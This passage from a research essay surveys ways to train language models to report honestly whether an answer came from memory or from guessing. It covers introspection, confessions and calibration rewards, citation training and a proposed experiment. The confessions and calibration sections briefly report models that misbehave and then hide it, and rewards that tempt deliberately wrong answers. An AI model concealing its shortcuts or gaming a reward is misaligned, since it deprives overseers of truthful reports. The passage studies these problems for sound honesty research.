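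Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models were introspecting. Singh and colleagues point out that training on the choices could also have stored a fact about each buyer, which the model later retrieved like any other fact. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which trains models to report behaviours they have learned, leaves the same question to future work. A stored description would work well for Macbeth, whose weights never change, but badly for source reports, because a model may recall one page range and guess the next.

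How accurately a model describes a preference also seems to depend on where the model stores it. Atkinson and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters that made good choices but described them inaccurately. When they let training change only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, the descriptions became markedly more accurate. They suggest that a model can describe a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for later layers to put it into words. This could be a problem for source reports, because Saynova and colleagues found that guesses depended mostly on late layers.

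### Accurate reports that bypass the process

Training can also produce reports that are accurate but not grounded in the activity they describe. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small models to report how active a particular neuron had been when they read a particular word. After ordinary training on correct examples, the reports closely matched the neuron's activity on new text. But when the researchers overwrote that activity with a different value, reports on neurons in late layers were usually unrelated to the new value. The models had learned to predict the activity from other signals, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass.

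Their remedy was to overwrite the neuron during training as well, and train the model to report the new value:

$$\mathcal{L} = w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{natural}} + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{overwritten}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{drift}}$$

The first term penalizes errors about the neuron's natural activity, the second penalizes errors about the values the researchers put in, and the third penalizes changes in the model's ordinary output. The weights $w$ and $\beta$ set the balance between them. Training with this loss removed most of the bypass and made the reports more accurate on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali. But the skill didn't carry over to neurons or layers absent from training.

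Source reports could go wrong in the same way. A model might learn to report that it is guessing whenever it gives page numbers for an obscure paper, and those reports would be wrong for the few page ranges it had stored.

### Confessions

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described training a version of GPT-5 to write a "confession" on request after its answer, stating whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. They rewarded the confession only for honesty and kept that reward separate from the reward for the answer, so the model gained nothing by hiding a shortcut. In tests that tried to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This figure depends on how often the model misbehaved as well as how often it confessed, so a model that broke the rules in 5% of cases and confessed to one in eight of them would score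 about the same.

This method works best when a grader can compare the confession with something the model visibly did, such as changing a test file. A grader can't see whether a page number came from memory, so it might reward whichever source report sounds most plausible. Source reports would need labels based on other evidence. Rewarding the confession separately is still worth copying, because a model that loses points for admitting a guess will learn not to admit it.

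### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and rewarded it by

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the model does best to state $q=p$, which gives an expected reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model has no reason to give a worse answer just to be sure about its confidence.

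Some other penalties give a model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, even if the model honestly reported a confidence of 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with a reported confidence of 0 would score higher, at 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs. Two thirds of the questions lacked one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. On new questions of this type, the model's calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for right answers. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%. On six other question sets, calibration error averaged 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the other model, so the stated confidence was still often far off. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses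 the confidence a model states about its reasoning.

This training teaches a model to estimate whether it is right. When both needed paragraphs were missing, the model could still answer correctly by recalling the answer from its weights or by guessing well, and it received the same reward either way.

### Naming the document behind a fact

Source-aware training comes closer to producing a source report, because it teaches the model to name the training document that supports its answer. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, generated 100,000 short documents about invented people and gave each document an identifier. They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on all of the documents, then used half of them to teach it to answer questions with a citation. The best version correctly answered 88.8% of questions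 about the other half, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3% of those correct answers.

The identifiers contained the first three letters of the surnames in each document, which might have made them easy to guess. When the identifiers were random digits instead, the model still chose the right document 39.8% of the time. Both results depended on putting the identifier after every sentence. When the identifier appeared only once, at the end of the document, the model could cite documents reasonably well only if it first wrote out the rest of the document from memory.

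Training a model to cite its sources is much harder with real text. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B on Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and invented documents, with titles as identifiers. When they only added the title at the end of each piece of text, 2.4% of the model's citations for questions about scientific papers were correct. Adding generated practice questions raised this to 32.6%. Some of these questions gave the title and asked for facts, while others asked for an answer with its sources. The added material came to about seven times as much text as the original documents.

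Some correct citations could still come from guessing a title that fits the answer. For questions about the invented documents, the researchers ranked all 6,822 titles by similarity to each answer, and the right title ranked 208th on average. Citations were correct 55.9% of the time when the title was easy to guess and 40.0% when it was hardest, so guessing helped but can't explain most of the result.

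Both methods teach a model to link facts to documents rather than just guess the source from the wording. But they reward the model for naming a document that supports the answer, even if the answer didn't come from there. Khalifa and colleagues partly avoided this problem by putting each fact in only one document, whereas a fact on the web may appear on hundreds of pages. Both methods also make the model choose from a list of real documents, so even a guessed answer gets a source. Letting the model answer "no source" would bring this training much closer to distinguishing recall from reconstruction.

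### A proposed training experiment

Some evidence suggests that training can make use of the difference between memorized and new wording. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, trained a chat model to prefer either a memorized passage or its paraphrase, depending on whether an instruction allowed copying. With copying forbidden, the model reproduced 7.6% of a set of web passages, down from 19.9% before training. With copying allowed, it quoted 27.5% of a set of well-known books and poems, almost the same as the 28.0% before. In the underlying base model, training on random passages reduced copying much less than training on memorized ones. However, the training changed only what the model wrote and didn't teach it to report anything.

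A proposed experiment, which has no results yet, would adapt the two-model test with invented Swedes to the publication years of obscure papers from a workshop that ran for five years. Researchers would start from a model with public training data and train two copies of it, including the years in copy A's training text and leaving them out of copy B's.

Suppose copy A gives the right year for a paper two thirds of the time, and copy B, which has to guess, gives it one fifth of the time. The share of copy A's right answers that depend on having read the year is then

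$$\frac{a-b}{a} = \frac{2/3 - 1/5}{2/3} = 0.7$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two success rates. The calculation assumes that reading the year never makes the model miss one it would otherwise have guessed. Under the definition of recall used here, each right answer from copy A has a 70% chance of being recalled.

The researchers would then train copy A to state the probability $q$ that it recalled the year, and score it by the squared error. If the true probability is 0.7, the expected cost is

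$$0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2$$

An honest report of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for claiming certainty with $q=1$ and 0.25 for stating 0.5. Overstating or understating its memory therefore increases the model's expected penalty.

In a test of source reports, whether an answer is right should not predict whether it was recalled or reconstructed. Suppose half of the test answers are recalled, and 90% of the recalled answers are right but only 30% of the reconstructed ones. If a model reported recall exactly when its answer was right, its reports would be correct 80% of the time, even if it had no access to the source of its answers. Researchers can prevent this by making right answers equally common in both groups.

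| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled | Copy A's text gives the true year | Copy A's text gives a false year, which the model repeats |
| Reconstructed | Neither text gives the year, and the model guesses correctly | Neither text gives the year, and the model guesses incorrectly |

With right and wrong answers balanced in this way, a model that reports only whether it is right would do no better than chance. Researchers would also have to control for confidence, as in the test with the Uppsala family.

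The next test would use other kinds of details, such as page ranges, birthplaces and quotations. Success is far from certain, since the reports in Tang and colleagues' study did not carry over to new neurons. The researchers would also intervene on the model's internal activity. If copy A gives 2014 for two papers but has read the year of only one, they could swap the cached internal states of the two answers without changing the visible text. If the model's reports of source are grounded in those states, the swap should change the reports.

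Researchers would have to try this at several layers, because a failure at one layer wouldn't show that the report ignores the internal state. In the experiment by Rubin and colleagues, the fully trained model's accuracy at finding the altered sentence fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when they made the change six layers later.

### What could go wrong

Training on these examples could make their labels false. If an example shows the model answering "2014" and reporting a guess, the model may store the year during training and later recall it instead of guessing. Atmakuru and Goyal found that models learn false statements from their own reasoning in much the same way. Researchers could reduce this risk by training only on the report, not the answer, and by testing the model on other papers. Any further training might also erase a stored year, so they would still need to compare the copies again afterward.

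A model trained on out-of-date labels can still describe its current behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3 8B to predict whether its answer to a question would change if they removed a hint. The labels described the model's behaviour before training, which then changed somewhat. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model described its new behaviour 79% of the time. This worked only when the training also penalized changes in behaviour. Source labels would be harder to check, because researchers can remove a hint in seconds but have to train another copy to find out whether a model recalled a year.

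Freezing the part of the model that answers might keep the labels valid. Tang and colleagues tried something similar, using the original weights while the model read the text and the newly trained weights only for the report. The reports were accurate on natural activity but did not follow overwritten values at all, even in early layers, where ordinary training had partly worked. A model may need to change how it processes the text before it can give a grounded report.

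Models could also learn "from memory" as a figure of speech. People write this about famous poems and family recipes, so a model might use it for any well-known work, whether or not it had stored the passage. Asking for a probability doesn't solve the problem, since a model can also learn to answer "90%" out of habit. A better check is to ask both copies about the same papers. Copy A should report recall much more often than copy B, whose training data never included the years.

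Longer answers need a separate label for each detail, since a reference can combine a recalled author with a guessed page range. Details can also depend on each other, as when GPT-4.1 gave the wrong year and a volume number that matched it. To test whether a model recalled a volume number, researchers would have to give both copies of the model the same year before comparing the volume numbers they produce.

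### Checking without asking the model

Someone who only needs a correct reference can look it up and see whether the page range is right, regardless of how the model produced it. For published papers, this is easier and more reliable than any source report now available. But a lookup doesn't show why the model made an error, and it helps less with facts that no trustworthy source records.

If a model's training data are public, researchers can also search them for the text of an answer. A match alone doesn't establish recall, so *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) tries to rule out chance matches, code, boilerplate and heavily duplicated text. Its strictest measure counts only natural-language matches of at least 50 tokens whose opening appears fewer than ten times in the training data. A year or a page range is too short to qualify, so this search is more useful for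 long quotations than for the details models most often get wrong in references.

Quotations are the easiest to check, because a program can compare them with the source character by character. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested how much such checking helps with medical answers in *Verifiable by Construction* (September 2026). They gave fourteen models relevant sections of four clinical guidelines and asked 222 generated questions. The models had to support each claim with an exact quotation. A program checked the wording, allowing for differences in formatting and marked omissions, and another language model judged whether the quotation supported the whole claim. The table shows the results for five of the models, as shares of all their claims.

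| | Has an exact quotation | Quotation supports the whole claim | Support found in the quotation or the sections supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most of the shortfall came from details that the quotations left out. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should take 81 mg of aspirin daily from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation gave the dose and the purpose but not the week. A clinician who saw that the quotation was genuine might assume it covered the starting week too.

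Claude Opus 5 wrote more long sentences than GPT-5.4, so each quotation had more to support, but it also did worse on sentences of similar length. Telling the models to support every point of a claim improved results for most of them, though a gap remained. The judging model's assessments of support are probably sound, since they closely matched those of two of the researchers on a sample of 70 cases.

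The last column suggests that the guidelines supported most of the claims and that the models had quoted too little. It doesn't show where the extra details came from. A model could have taken the twelfth week from another sentence in the guideline or recalled it correctly from training. A longer quotation would be enough for the clinician in either case. Zhang and colleagues also note that a fully supported claim can still be wrong if the guideline is out of date.

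Source-aware training could make answers from a model's weights checkable by having the model name a document that a program can open and search. Huang, Chen and colleagues found that combining citations from memory with ordinary document search generally worked better than either alone. Citations from memory helped most when the search returned poor results.
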